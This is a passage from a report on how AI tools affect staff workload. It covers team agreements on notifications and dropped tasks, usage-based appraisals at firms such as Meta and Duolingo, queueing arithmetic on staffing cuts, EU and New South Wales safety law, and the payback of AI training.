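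**Predictable time off.** In *Making Time Off Predictable—and Required* (2009), Leslie Perlow and Jessica Porter describe an experiment with project teams at BCG, where consultants were used to being available at all hours. Each team member had to take a planned evening off every week, without checking messages. Consultants on these teams were more satisfied with their jobs and their work-life balance than colleagues on other teams. The teams also met every week to discuss the arrangement, so the free evening may not explain all of the difference.

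**Redesigning team schedules.** *Does a Flexibility/Support Organizational Initiative Improve High-Tech Employees' Well-Being?* (Moen, Kelly and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial with 867 IT workers at a large US company. Some work groups took part in a programme that gave staff more control over when and where they worked and taught managers to support employees' lives outside work. Over 12 months, the programme reduced burnout and stress among people who had joined the study before the company announced a merger, but had few effects among those who joined afterwards. The trial has the strongest design of the four studies, and the programme changed how whole groups worked instead of asking individuals to behave differently.

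There is less evidence for protecting time for conversation. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a two-year study of software developers using AI code completion. The developers spent more of their effort on coding and less on managing projects, which the researchers interpreted as a move from collaborative to independent work. This finding is a reason to make room for conversation, but it doesn't show that scheduled check-ins reduce strain.

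### A written team agreement

The experiments suggest making rules for the whole team, including its manager, and keeping them beyond a trial month. The following example is for the analyst and her four coworkers. Its times and limits are starting points for discussion.

| Question | What the team agrees |
|---|---|
| Who owns which tasks? | The analyst owns the reports, the accountant the financial tables, the product manager the product descriptions and the sales manager the presentations. Anyone may try a colleague's task with AI after asking the owner, who decides whether to use the result. |
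| Who pays for the help? | Reviewing a colleague's attempt or coaching her counts as work. If it takes the owner more than an hour a week, the team leader takes something else off her list. |
| What does the team drop when it adds something? | A new regular task that needs more than an hour a week starts only after the team leader has written down what will stop. Experiments end after two weeks unless the team decides to keep them. |
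| When may agents send notifications? | At 11:00 and 15:30. Work that an agent finishes later waits until the next morning. Agents send nothing to phones. |
| What is urgent? | A mistake that has reached a client. Whoever finds it phones the person responsible. |
| When is nobody available? | At lunch and after 17:30. If a deadline makes evening work unavoidable, each person still has one evening that week, fixed in advance, when a colleague covers for her. |
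| Which decisions need a pause? | Before a recommendation goes to a client, the analyst writes down the best argument against it. |
| When does the team talk? | For 20 minutes on Tuesdays and Thursdays, about what people have tried, what has been added and what should stop. |

Under these rules, the charts would have been proposed in January as a two-week experiment. When the sales manager asked for them for all ten clients, the team leader would have had to free up five hours a week by cutting two or three reports, which take two hours each. The team might still have chosen the charts, because clients may value them more than another report, but it would have decided while it could still say no.

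The rule about dropping something also has to cover work that AI creates for people who don't use it. If the accountant now spends an hour a week checking tables that colleagues made with AI, that hour belongs on the list even though she doesn't use AI herself.

Clients and other departments also need to know the rules. A short note saying that the team answers messages by the end of the next morning, with a phone number for emergencies, deals with the problem that the Dutch participants most often failed to overcome. The team leader has to follow the rules too. If the leader forwards even one agent's report at 21:00, staff will conclude that they are expected to read messages in the evening, even if it is marked "no rush".

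### Why the rules fail when the target stays the same

The agreement itself takes time to follow. Suppose the analyst has to deliver twenty two-hour reports a week, which fills her 40 hours. The two team conversations add 40 minutes, and writing a counterargument for each report adds four minutes per report, or 80 minutes in total. She now has 42 hours of work. Kushlev and Dunn found no clear gain in productivity from batching, and the studies of breaks found none either, so she can't count on following the rules to save her those two hours.

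She can complete 19 reports a week within the agreement, but not 20. To reach 20, she might skip the conversations, write the same counterargument every time, or start agents at lunch so that their drafts are ready by one o'clock. She might also keep every rule and do the remaining two hours of work at home, with notifications off. The agreement would then appear to succeed because nobody sees those two hours.

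A manager who can't lower the target should cut the agreement down to what staff have time to do in a week. Notification times and the rule about dropping tasks come first because they take almost no effort. Staff can limit counterarguments to the two or three recommendations where a mistake would be serious.

After a month or so, the following signs suggest that the rules exist only on paper:

- The list of added tasks grows while the list of dropped ones stays empty.
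- Owners learn about a colleague's attempt at their task only when it reaches them for correction.
- More and more messages count as urgent, and most come from the same client or manager.
- Agents start many of their runs at lunchtime or just before people leave, and somebody opens the results before the next morning.
- People apologise for taking a break or cancel their free evening, and always for the same deadline.

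If the same deadline or quota keeps causing the exceptions, reminding people of the rules won't help. The team leader should take the two lists to whoever set the deadline or quota, because the lists show how many hours of work the team has taken on since then.

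## Setting output targets, staffing levels and incentives

A team leader can show that a team has more work than it has time to do, but someone more senior usually decides its quota, its number of posts and what counts towards promotion. Those decisions can exhaust staff even when the AI works well.

Problems often begin when a budget counts on time savings before the AI tool has delivered them. Suppose the insurance company that employs the claims handler plans to give her department an AI assistant in March, and the supplier forecasts that it will save 20% of everyone's time. The finance department includes that saving in the January budget and cuts two posts. For two months the remaining staff do the extra work without the tool, and then they have to learn it when they are already behind. Because the budget now depends on the forecast, a manager who finds that the real saving is smaller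 also has a reason to keep quiet.

Human Resources Director's *Is AI making employees' workloads heavier?* (2026) describes a survey by Korn Ferry, a consultancy that sells advice on reorganising work. In the survey, 63% of employees said AI made them more efficient, but 52% said it had increased the number of tasks expected in their role, and 61% felt they were doing more than one role. The figures don't show how many of the 61% had taken over tasks from colleagues whom AI was supposed to replace.

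Staffing can fall without dismissals. Petzlberger (2026) found no reports of mass layoffs due to AI at the Austrian firms she studied, but AI did keep firms from hiring new people. This is kinder than redundancy, but if a colleague leaves and isn't replaced, the remaining staff still have to do the parts of the job that AI can't.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, shrank in this way. It stopped most hiring in 2023 and later announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began hiring people for customer service again.

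### Rewards for using AI

Some employers have made AI use part of staff assessments. Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, announced in April 2025 that it would become "AI-first" and assess employees on their AI use. Munis (2026) reports in *‘I’m not going to force you’* that some employees asked whether the company wanted them to use AI for its own sake. A year later the chief executive, Luis von Ahn, said that Duolingo had dropped the measure because it was pushing "something that in some cases did not fit". The company now assesses employees on how well they do their jobs, whether or not they use AI.

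The consultancy Accenture began tracking how often its senior staff logged in to its AI tools each week. *Adopt or Else* (Jordamøn, 2026) quotes an internal email, first reported by the Financial Times, telling them that their use of the tools would be "a visible input to talent discussions" when the company decided on promotions that summer. Fortune (2026) reported that the rule did not apply to staff based in 12 European countries or working on US federal contracts.

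Meta has gone further. eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) reported in February that the company was now grading employees on how well they used AI, and Bedard and colleagues write that it counts AI-generated lines of code when it assesses engineers. One employee also built a leaderboard of the 250 colleagues who used the most tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill use. The leaderboard disappeared two days after the press discovered it, but this was not a change of policy. Fortune (2026) quotes a notice blaming the closure on leaked data, and Meta said that the employee had made the decision alone. An official dashboard of engineers' token use reportedly remained.

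Tokens and lines of code are poor measures of work. An agent left repeating itself overnight without progress uses far more tokens than one precise prompt that solves the problem. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes a software engineer at Microsoft who used up tokens to avoid looking like a low user. SHRM, the American association for personnel managers, calls this habit "tokenmaxxing" and reports that Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard of AI activity. Counting AI-written code also creates work for colleagues, who have to review every additional line.

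A usage target can also penalise employees for rightly choosing not to use AI. Munis cites a survey by WalkMe, a software company, in which more than a third of employees had skipped AI on some tasks because it would have interrupted them or taken longer. Some may not have learned the tool well enough, but others were probably right. If appraisals depend on usage, those employees have to choose between the faster method and a better appraisal.

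Omnisend, a marketing software company, offered raises of 2% to 4% to outstanding AI users, judged by the time and money they save, the results of their AI workflows and how many colleagues adopt those workflows. This is a better measure because it rewards results more than activity. It would still reward the wrong people if the savings left out the hours colleagues spend fixing those users' work.

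### The employers' case for pushing

Employers have serious reasons to push staff to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation, and that teams asking for more people first had to show why AI could not do the work. He argued that anyone who stood still would slowly fail. If rival insurers can process claims more cheaply, the claims handler's employer may lose customers and eventually close her department. She would then have to look for a job while lacking the skills other insurers want.

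The tools also have to save more than they cost. Suppose a licence costs $200 a month and an hour of a handler's time costs $40. Ten licences then cost $24,000 a year, as much as 600 hours of work, so the ten handlers together have to save about 11.5 hours a week for the company to break even. People often give up on a new tool before they have learned to use it, so it can be fair to expect everyone to try it properly for a month or two.

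There is little evidence that slow adopters put jobs at greater risk, though the claim is plausible. Bonney and colleagues found that employment tended to fall at US firms that used AI in more of their functions, while Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference in employment at Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Neither result shows what would have happened to those firms if they had held back, and the risk from competitors may take years to appear. Even if an employer is right about the competition, that only justifies adopting AI quickly, not raising targets before anyone has measured the savings.

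### Why staff need some idle time

A tool that speeds up work creates gaps in the day, which staff need because work arrives unevenly. A claims handler may get nothing for an hour and then three claims in ten minutes, one of which takes all afternoon. Managers are tempted to fill every gap, but if she has no idle time, she can never catch up after a rush.

The simplest standard model of a queue has one person, jobs that arrive at random and jobs that vary widely in length. If u is the share of her time that she is busy, the average wait before she starts on a job, measured in average job lengths, is

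W = u ÷ (1 − u)

This follows from counting the jobs in two ways. A new job waits for all the jobs ahead of it, and each takes one job length on average, so W is also the average number of jobs ahead. In the time it takes to do one job, u new jobs arrive on average, and each stays for its wait plus its own length, or W + 1. The average number of jobs present is therefore u × (W + 1). Setting this equal to W gives the formula.

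| Share of time busy | Average wait in job lengths | Wait if a claim takes one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 hour |
| 80% | 4 | 4 hours, or half a working day |
| 90% | 9 | 9 hours |
| 95% | 19 | 19 hours, or more than two working days |

Raising a claims handler's workload from 80% to 95% of her capacity gets the employer 19% more work from her, but makes customers wait almost five times as long. At 100%, the queue keeps growing. She then also has to answer calls from customers asking about their claims, which takes time she doesn't have.

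Waits in real teams are usually shorter than this. If every claim took the same time, the wait would be half as long. If five people shared one queue, a claim would wait about 0.6 job lengths when they were busy 80% of the time and 3.5 when they were busy 95% of the time. Those waits are much shorter, but they still increase sixfold. Delays also matter less when deadlines are distant, and people can use quiet periods for tasks that they can put down when something urgent arrives. But AI may lengthen waits if it makes most jobs quick and a few very slow, because one slow job delays everything behind it.

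### When a forecast saving of 20% turns out to be 8%

Suppose the claims department has ten handlers, who each work 40 hours a week and have their own queue. Together they receive 320 claims a week, and each claim takes an hour, so they are busy 80% of the time. If the tool cut the time per claim by 20%, the claims would take 256 hours, and eight handlers could process them while staying just as busy. The insurer cuts two posts on that basis, but the tool then saves only 8%.

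| Situation | Hours of claims work | Handlers | Share of time busy | Average wait in job lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 320 | 10 | 80% | 4 |
| The forecast | 256 | 8 | 80% | 4 |
| What happens | 294 | 8 | 92% | 11.5 |
| One of the eight is ill | 294 | 7 | 105% | Keeps growing |
| If the insurer had cut one post | 294 | 9 | 82% | 4.5 |

The tool has reduced the time each claim takes, but each handler now deals with 40 claims a week instead of 32, and customers wait almost three times as long. Whenever somebody is ill, the department falls behind by more than 14 hours a week. The mistake was to cut posts in expectation of a saving two and a half times as large as the actual one, though an outsider might conclude that the staff can't cope with AI.

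The insurer could have avoided this by measuring before it cut. The following order is an inference from the example, and the numbers are starting points:

1. Keep the old target and all the posts for at least three months after staff have learned the tool, and measure the net time saved, including colleagues' repairs.
2. Plan with the lower end of the measured range. If the estimates run from 4% to 12%, budget for 4%.
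3. Reduce posts, if at all, as people leave of their own accord, and decide which tasks will stop if the saving falls short.
4. Set a limit in advance, such as being busy more than 85% of the time for a month, at which the department gets help or a lower target.

Waiting means paying two salaries for a few months. Recruiting and training two new handlers after a failed cut may well cost more, and their colleagues would have to train them while working through the backlog.

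Some signs of trouble appear in budgets and performance figures before staff show strain. The budget may already include savings from a tool that nobody has yet, or AI use may rise every month while customers wait just as long. Later, the oldest open claim gets older each week, and people put off holidays because they dread the backlog when they return.

### Who gets the time that AI saves

If the insurer keeps all ten handlers, the 8% saving frees nearly 26 hours a week, or about two and a half hours each. The insurer can use the saving in several ways:

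| Use of the saving | Claims a week | Working week | What changes for the handlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 348 | 40 hours | They are as busy as before, with almost three more claims each |
| Pay | 348 | 40 hours | The same, but with a raise of up to about 4% |
| Slack | 320 | 40 hours | They are busy 74% of the time, and the average wait falls to 2.8 job lengths |
| Shorter hours | 320 | 36.8 hours | They are as busy as before and earn the same |

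The raise assumes that each additional claim is worth the $40 it used to cost, and that the insurer first pays for the licences out of the saving. The licences cost as much as nearly half of the 26 hours are worth, so an employer who turned the whole saving into shorter hours would lose money. Staff who expect every saved hour to raise their quota, however, have good reason to hide the time they save. Splitting the saving is therefore reasonable, and the split is easier to agree on before anyone knows how large the saving will be.

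*The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, a survey of managers and works councils (the elected bodies that represent employees) in Germany, found that three quarters of the managers and two thirds of the works council members saw productivity gains from AI. Only a minority of companies used these gains to cut staff. Most focused on better products, fewer errors, less overtime and less intense work, though these aims are self-reported. The works councils were more worried than the managers about losing room to make decisions and about AI making each person's performance more visible.

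### Shorter hours and the four-day week

An 8% saving shortens a 40-hour week by about three hours, enough for staff to go home early on Fridays. A four-day week of 32 hours needs a saving of 20%, or other changes such as fewer meetings.

A few small employers have used the time saved by AI to shorten working hours. Convictional, a software start-up with about a dozen staff, moved to a four-day week on full pay in 2025, and its chief executive, Roger Kirkness, credited AI with making it possible. Such a small software company is a weak guide for an insurer. Collective agreements about AI have mostly dealt with notice, retraining and job security, and seldom with hours.

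The evidence on how a shorter week affects staff is better, although it doesn't involve AI. Fan, Schor and colleagues (2025) followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries for *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being*. The organisations reorganised work to remove low-value tasks, then cut hours for six months without cutting pay. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction, mental health and physical health improved. The 285 employees at 12 comparison companies showed no such changes. People whose own hours fell the most reported the largest gains.

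The organisations had volunteered, so they probably included many where a shorter week was easy to arrange. Employees also rated their own health and may have wanted the trial to succeed. In an earlier six-month British pilot with 61 companies, revenue held roughly steady among those that supplied figures, but the pilot was too short to show whether customers or competitors would react.

Reorganising the work beforehand matters as much as the day off. If the claims handler has to process five days' claims in four, and no new tool or change to her work saves her a day, she works fewer hours but her work becomes 25% more intense.

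### Legal duties in the European Union

Employers in the European Union must consider workers' health and safety when they make these decisions. The main law is *Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1989), known as the Framework Directive. It is still in force, and each member state applies it through its own legislation. Article 6, in the consolidated text published by the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex (2008), requires employers to evaluate risks to workers' safety and health, including when they choose equipment, and to consider a worker's capabilities when assigning tasks. It also requires them to consult workers or their representatives on how "the planning and introduction of new technologies" would affect health, safety and working conditions.

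For the insurer, this means asking the handlers about workload while the AI assistant is still being planned, because a meeting the week before installation would come too late to change much. The assessment should cover what happens to the remaining eight handlers if the saving is smaller than forecast. This article requires the insurer to consult staff but doesn't let them veto the tool, although national law may give their representatives stronger rights.

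The directive does not explicitly mention stress or workload. *Psychosocial risks at work* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), explains that the directive covers psychosocial risks, such as excessive workload and lack of control, only indirectly and by interpretation. National rules range from statutory regimes in Belgium, Sweden and Finland to non-binding guidance in Ireland. In a 2025 survey cited in the briefing, 28% of EU workers said digital tools had increased their workload, and 48% said such tools set the pace of their work.

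Other EU laws leave gaps. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, note that the Platform Work Directive covers only platform work, such as delivery riding, and that the AI Act does not cover every system that manages staff. A system can also comply fully with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets. They want unions to bargain over the design of such systems, and cite an experiment at three German manufacturers in which consultation preserved productivity gains and improved jobs. Because the system was simulated and the results were the participants' own judgments, the experiment shows that both sides can agree on a design, but not how that design would work in practice.

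On 6 October 2026 the European Parliament voted 413 to 210 to ask for EU legislation on work-related stress, according to *MEPs urge EU executive to protect workers from psychosocial risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The vote creates no duties for employers. *Parliament Has Spoken* (Williams Jimenez, 2026) explains that the European Commission has three months to respond and is also drafting a Quality Jobs Act that could include such rules. Williams Jimenez argues for an explicit duty to assess workload, working time, autonomy and role clarity, with simpler procedures for small firms. On 9 December, *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) was still describing leaked drafts of the act, so employers should plan around the existing directive and their national law.

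### New South Wales

New South Wales has written AI and workload into its safety law more directly, but employers should check whether the main parts have started. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". Under its section 21A, a business must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the allocation of work by such a system does not put workers' health and safety at risk. It must consider whether this allocation leads to

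- excessive or unreasonable workloads;
- excessive or unreasonable measures of performance;
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance;
- unlawful discrimination.

The act received assent on 18 February 2026, according to the state regulator, SafeWork NSW. In June 2026, SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* stated that only the provisions for writing guidelines had started. The rest, including the workload duty, will begin on a date the state government has to announce, at least one month after the regulator publishes those guidelines.

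The most disputed part of New South Wales's new digital safety law lets union officials with a safety permit require a company to help them inspect a digital work system when they suspect a breach. A company that refuses can be fined up to 66,770 Australian dollars, according to *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, a summary by the law firm Mallesons. Business groups fear that officials could see emails and personnel files, and the opposition parties have promised to repeal the changes if they win the next state election. AIHS, Australia's main body for safety professionals, objects in *Calls for NSW government to rethink new digital safety laws for workplaces* (2026) that the law singles out technology and ignores the root cause, poor work design.

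The insurance example supports that objection. Section 21A would apply to software that assigns each claim to a handler, because that software allocates work. If a manager raises the quota because of an AI assistant that only writes up calls, section 21A may well not apply, since the assistant does not allocate work, although the decision has the same effect on staff.

A broader rule already covers such cases. Since 1 July 2026, employers in New South Wales have had to follow the state's code of practice on psychosocial hazards or show that they meet an equivalent or higher standard (Cueto, 2026, *Mental health reforms shift risk for NSW businesses*). Inspectors can act on a breach before anyone has suffered a psychological injury, and the regulator added 20 inspectors for these risks in March. On the same day the code became binding, the state made it harder to claim compensation for psychological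 injury by requiring workers to give details of specific incidents. A handler who has slowly worn out under a rising quota may find that difficult, so it is more important for her employer to record the workload assessment, the staffing calculation and employees' comments on both before the quota changes.

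## Training staff without adding to their load

An employer that keeps targets unchanged for the first three months gives staff a chance to learn the tool, but learning still adds to their work. In the job demands-resources model, training counts as a resource because it builds skill and control. An analyst who knows what her AI assistant does badly can decide when not to use it. But training also adds demands. It takes hours she would otherwise spend on reports, and a manager who has paid for a course will probably expect more from her afterwards.

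In a spring 2025 survey by the American Psychological Association, about one in five US workers felt pressure from their employer to use AI (described in Frueh, 2025, *Retraining Workers for the Age of AI*). *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (Hashim, Kosar and van der Klaauw, 2026) found that a sizeable share of Americans considered AI training important, but that a significant share of employers did not yet offer it.

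### When training pays back

Suppose the analyst spends ten hours on a course and its exercises, then loses another three because she works more slowly until she is used to the tool. After that, the tool saves her two hours a week, about the average among AI users in the Census Bureau's survey. She makes up the 13 hours in 13 ÷ 2 = 6.5 weeks.

This holds only if the 13 hours replace some of her normal work. She writes ten four-hour reports a week, so her manager has to remove about three of her twenty reports over a fortnight. The employer recovers that time within seven weeks.

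If she still has to deliver all twenty, she works 93 hours that fortnight instead of 80. The employer loses no output, so it gains as soon as the tool saves time. She gets those 13 extra hours of her own time back only if she can leave two hours early each week for the next six and a half weeks. But most chatbot users in the Danish survey spent the time they saved on other work.

The payback period depends heavily on the saving:

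| Net time saved a week | Weeks until the 13 hours are paid back |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 3.25 |
| 2 hours | 6.5 |
| 1 hour | 13 |
| 30 minutes | 26 |

More than a third of users in the Census Bureau's survey saved less than an hour a week. They would need more than three months to recover the time spent on the same training, if they recovered it at all. A team also has to make up the hours spent training people who don't keep using the tool. If ten people each spend 13 hours on training and only six keep using the tool, saving 12 hours a week between them, the team needs almost 11 weeks to recover the 130 hours. This calculation leaves out the time colleagues spend answering the learners' questions.

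### Employer support and the use of AI

The largest source of data on what employers do to support AI use is the Danish survey of 11 occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers in the same occupation whose employers had taken different steps. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided a company version and offered training, 93% of workers had used a chatbot on the job and 28% did so daily, compared with about 41% and 7% where employers did none of these things.

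With all three kinds of support, 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Humlum and Vestergaard specify in their summary that this means per day of use, so someone who uses a chatbot only on Mondays and saves an hour each time saves one hour a week.

Encouraging staff to use chatbots costs little but seems to matter. Among workers whose employers offered only encouragement, 76% had used a chatbot, compared with 69% of those offered only training and 57% of those offered only a company chatbot. Users whose employers encouraged them also reported larger time savings, better quality and more job satisfaction. Those who had training or a company chatbot but no encouragement reported smaller benefits.

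Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that such courses may aim to prevent misuse rather than save time. Training was strongly linked to workers reporting new tasks, especially in ethics and compliance. A course mostly about rules could therefore give staff more to check without speeding up their work. An employer may have good legal reasons to run one, but should count it as added work.

These are associations, and Humlum and Vestergaard call the comparison descriptive. Employers chose what to offer, and those that encouraged chatbots were slightly younger, more productive and more often private. The results held when the researchers controlled for these differences and for workers' tasks. But an employer may start encouraging chatbots because its staff are already getting good results from them. Encouragement may also bring in people who have less use for a chatbot, which would lower the average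 benefit among users and bias the comparison the other way. The figures also don't measure whether anyone felt less strained.

The Copilot trial also suggests that employers influence how much their staff use AI. Dillon and colleagues examined why some people with a licence used the assistant much more than others. In the May 2025 version of their paper, the firm a person worked for explained 25.6% of the variation in use. How much the person had emailed, met and written before the trial explained only 11.8%, and the firm's industry explained 4.5%. People used Copilot in an average of 6% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and 75% at the firm with the highest.

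Training may partly explain these differences, but the researchers had no record of which firms provided it and could not separate its effect from that of management or other differences between firms. Some firms held introductory sessions, which may have contributed to an early peak, when 55% of licence holders used Copilot in a week. In the last two months, weekly use was about 37%. If the sessions helped, one at the start was apparently not enough to keep everyone using the tool. The drop isn't necessarily a failure, since some people may have found that Copilot did little for them.

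### Does confidence protect people from strain?

Getting staff to use AI more is a poor goal if it wears them out, so several researchers have asked whether people who feel capable with AI suffer less from using it. They call this feeling AI self-efficacy. *The Perils of Perfection* defines self-efficacy in learning AI as a person's belief in their ability to acquire, understand and use AI concepts and technologies.

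Kim and Lee surveyed 416 South Korean professionals in three waves. According to Fang and colleagues' summary, AI adoption had no significant direct link to burnout, but it was linked to more job stress, which in turn was linked to more burnout. This indirect link was weaker among people with high AI self-efficacy, or confidence in their ability to use AI. *How does human-AI collaboration task complexity affect employee work engagement?* offers the explanation that confident employees are more likely to see a complex AI task as a manageable challenge, look for information and keep trying when something goes wrong.

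A related Korean study, *Navigating AI transitions* (Jeong, Kim and Lee, 2024), surveyed 375 workers three times, five to six weeks apart. The first survey covered AI adoption and managers' behaviour, the second covered job stress, and the third covered physical health. Workers whose company had adopted AI one standard deviation more than average reported 0.31 standard deviations more stress, and each standard deviation of stress was associated with 0.28 standard deviations worse health. Multiplying the two gives a small indirect link between AI adoption and health, about −0.09. The direct link was practically zero.

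In this study, the protective factor was coaching by a manager, which meant giving regular feedback, discussing her own experience and believing that the employee can improve. The coefficient for the combination of AI adoption and coaching was −0.305. Taken at face value, this means that the link between AI adoption and stress almost vanishes for people whose manager coaches one standard deviation more than average (0.311 − 0.305 = 0.006) and doubles to about 0.62 for those whose manager coaches one standard deviation less than average.

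The design can't show that AI caused the stress or that coaching prevented it. The researchers measured stress only once, so companies that adopted AI may have been stressful places already. A manager who coaches well may also set better deadlines, which could itself reduce stress. Participants rated how widely their company used AI in areas such as marketing and finance, not how much they used it themselves, and Jeong, Kim and Lee admit that people may have understood "AI" differently. Of the 718 people who answered the first survey, only 375 completed all three, and anyone too stressed to continue is missing from the results.

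Confidence may also be too weak to make up for a badly planned rollout. Fang and colleagues cite a three-wave study of 600 employees who used AI, in which those with more technostress from AI tended to be more exhausted (a coefficient of 0.33) and those with more confidence tended to be less exhausted (−0.16). By these figures, someone would need about two standard deviations more confidence to offset one standard deviation more technostress. Reducing the causes of technostress, such as constant tool changes, is likely to help more than a course on coping with them.

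In *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout*, Wang and Li (2026) measured burnout in 313 Chinese employees twice, a month apart. People who used AI more at the start had slightly more burnout (0.11 standard deviations) a month later, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier burnout. AI use explained only about 1% of the differences in later burnout beyond what the other factors explained.

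Among the separate dimensions of burnout, AI use had no clear link to later exhaustion (0.08) but a stronger one to reduced professional efficacy (0.30). Heavier users also later enjoyed their work slightly less. Wang and Li think people may get less satisfaction from their own abilities when AI does the central parts of a task. If so, a course that only gets people to use AI more could leave them feeling less capable. A month is a short time, though, and the link could have other causes, such as a reorganisation that brought in AI and unsettled staff.

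*The forgotten middle* found that job insecurity related to AI was highest among employees with moderate confidence, not those with the least. It proposes that people with little confidence have stopped trying to keep up, while those in the middle know enough to see the threat but doubt that they can cope. A short introductory course with no further help might leave a person in a similar position. But the paper compares different people, so it doesn't show how one person's worries change as she learns.

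*The impact of artificial intelligence application on employees' job insecurity* found that moderate AI use went with less job insecurity and heavy use with more. Employees' confidence strengthened the first association and weakened the second, with coefficients of about −0.13 and −0.12.

Even if confidence does protect people, training may not provide it. *Analysis of latent profiles and influencing factors of artificial intelligence anxiety* found that newly recruited nurses who had received AI training were more often in the group with low anxiety about AI and high acceptance of it. But the nurses answered questions only once, and those who already liked technology may have been readier to sign up for training. Confidence can also be misplaced, as it was among the developers in METR's first experiment.

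### Proposals that join skills to well-being

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, treats strain as a matter of how employers organise jobs. HCAMag's *AI adoption raises psychosocial risks at work, ILO warns* reports that an ILO working paper links AI systems to cognitive overload and more intense work. According to HSE Review's *Psychosocial risks linked to 840,000 annual deaths, says ILO*, a broader ILO report recommends better workload management, clearer roles, supportive leadership and more worker participation. The 840,000 deaths are from health conditions linked to risks such as long hours, job insecurity and bullying, according to UN News' *Long hours, stress and harassment* (2026). That figure covers all kinds of work and can't be blamed on AI. The report's recommendations are also general, but an employer can apply each of them to training.

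Worker participation would mean letting staff help decide which of their tasks change. *Perceived AI support and work outcomes* argues that employees may make better use of new technology when they redesign their own work from the bottom up, and Aloisi and De Stefano want unions to bargain over the systems that manage staff. For a master's thesis, van Ingen (2025), in *Crafting the AI-Integrated Workplace*, tested a 14-day online course based on the bottom-up idea. Its three modules taught employees to

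- work out which of their tasks AI suits;
- look for knowledge, support from colleagues and chances to learn;
- simplify the demanding parts of working with AI.

Each module had videos, exercises and goals to try out in the day's work. Compared with 33 people who had no training, the 28 who finished used AI more often (an effect of 1.08 standard deviations), thought it fitted their tasks better (0.81) and did more to simplify demanding work (0.87). These effects are very large for a two-week course and are probably overestimates. Van Ingen did not assign people at random, and 65.5% of the trained group dropped out, compared with 31.9% of the others. Those who stayed were probably keener or had more time. The main outcomes did not include burnout, so the course may have changed how people work with AI without making them less tired.

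The dropout rate is a reason to give staff protected learning time, which is the most direct way to apply the ILO's advice on workload. People easily put off an online course they can take at any time when they are busy, and the busiest people most need relief. Jeong, Kim and Lee also recommend that employers provide adequate training, resources and support while they introduce AI. The evidence that such support reduces strain comes from surveys. Feng and colleagues linked learning resources to less burnout among developers, and a study of 320 healthcare and IT workers in the review by Fang and colleagues linked training, personalisation and feedback to better outcomes. Neither study tested whether the timing of the learning matters.

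For the analyst, protected time could mean five two-hour blocks, for example on Wednesday mornings, with the three reports already off her list. The blocks should be in the team calendar, and none should be cancelled for a client's request unless the manager sets a new date the same day.

In those blocks, the analyst should also learn when not to use AI. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes competence with AI as a set of practical skills, including writing precise prompts and filtering and verifying output. Van Ingen similarly advises employers to prioritize the fit between AI and particular tasks over abstract teaching about AI. She could bring five of her own tasks to the course, do each with and without the assistant, and note the time, the mistakes and how tiring it was. If she does better without the assistant on two of them, her manager should accept that as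 a useful result. Nobody seems to have tested whether such exercises reduce strain, but they could at least spare her from using AI where it slows her down.

Peer coaching has a good rationale but little direct evidence. People learn a tool partly by asking colleagues, and to do that they need psychological safety, which here means feeling safe admitting that they don't understand it. Dennis Stolle, a psychologist at the APA, discusses psychological safety in *Psychological Safety in the AI Workplace with the APA*, an interview with Sosa. The trade site Verdict describes a South Korean study that linked AI adoption to lower psychological safety, and lower psychological safety to depression. If AI makes people more reluctant to ask for help, telling them to ask won't be enough. In van Ingen's experiment, the trained group did not look for more support or knowledge than before, although a whole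 module of the training was about doing so. It makes more sense for the employer to arrange the coaching than to rely on staff to seek it out.

A coach who gives eight colleagues half an hour each per week spends four hours on it, a tenth of a 40-hour week. The employer should cut her other duties by the same amount, or the strain will only move to the most capable user. She should not help appraise the colleagues she coaches, so that they can show her their failures.

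Managers need training too, though not mainly in prompting. Jeong, Kim and Lee, who found that coaching was linked to lower stress, recommend leadership programmes that teach mentoring and support. The ILO also calls for supportive leadership, and Van Ingen found that the effect of the course depended on how much leaders supported AI. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that was not about AI, in which a programme that included manager training reduced burnout for some IT workers. Manager training for AI should also cover workload, for example how to calculate net time saved and decide what work a team will drop.

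Junior staff need separate attention because someone who starts with an AI assistant may never acquire the skills that Bainbridge was concerned people would lose. Fang and colleagues cite interviews in which young professionals who used generative AI described depending on it and losing skills. Interviews can't show how common this is. Some of those skills may matter less in future, but juniors will find it hard to judge a report written by AI if they can't write one themselves.

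A reasonable precaution is to have a new analyst write her first ten reports by hand and one in five after that. If a report takes four hours by hand and two with the assistant, writing one in five by hand adds two hours to every five reports. Her quota has to allow for that time, or she will quietly use the assistant for every report.

### A trial of training that measures strain

None of these proposals has the kind of evidence that ambient scribes have. No finished trial known by December 2026 had randomly assigned training in AI use and measured strain. The three randomised trials in the review by Fang and colleagues tested AI tools or programmes, not lessons in using AI. *AI-driven adaptive training for utility employees* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) came close. It reports an experiment at a Chinese power company that examined cognitive load and included 2,574 employees in its analysis,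 but AI delivered the training and was not its subject.

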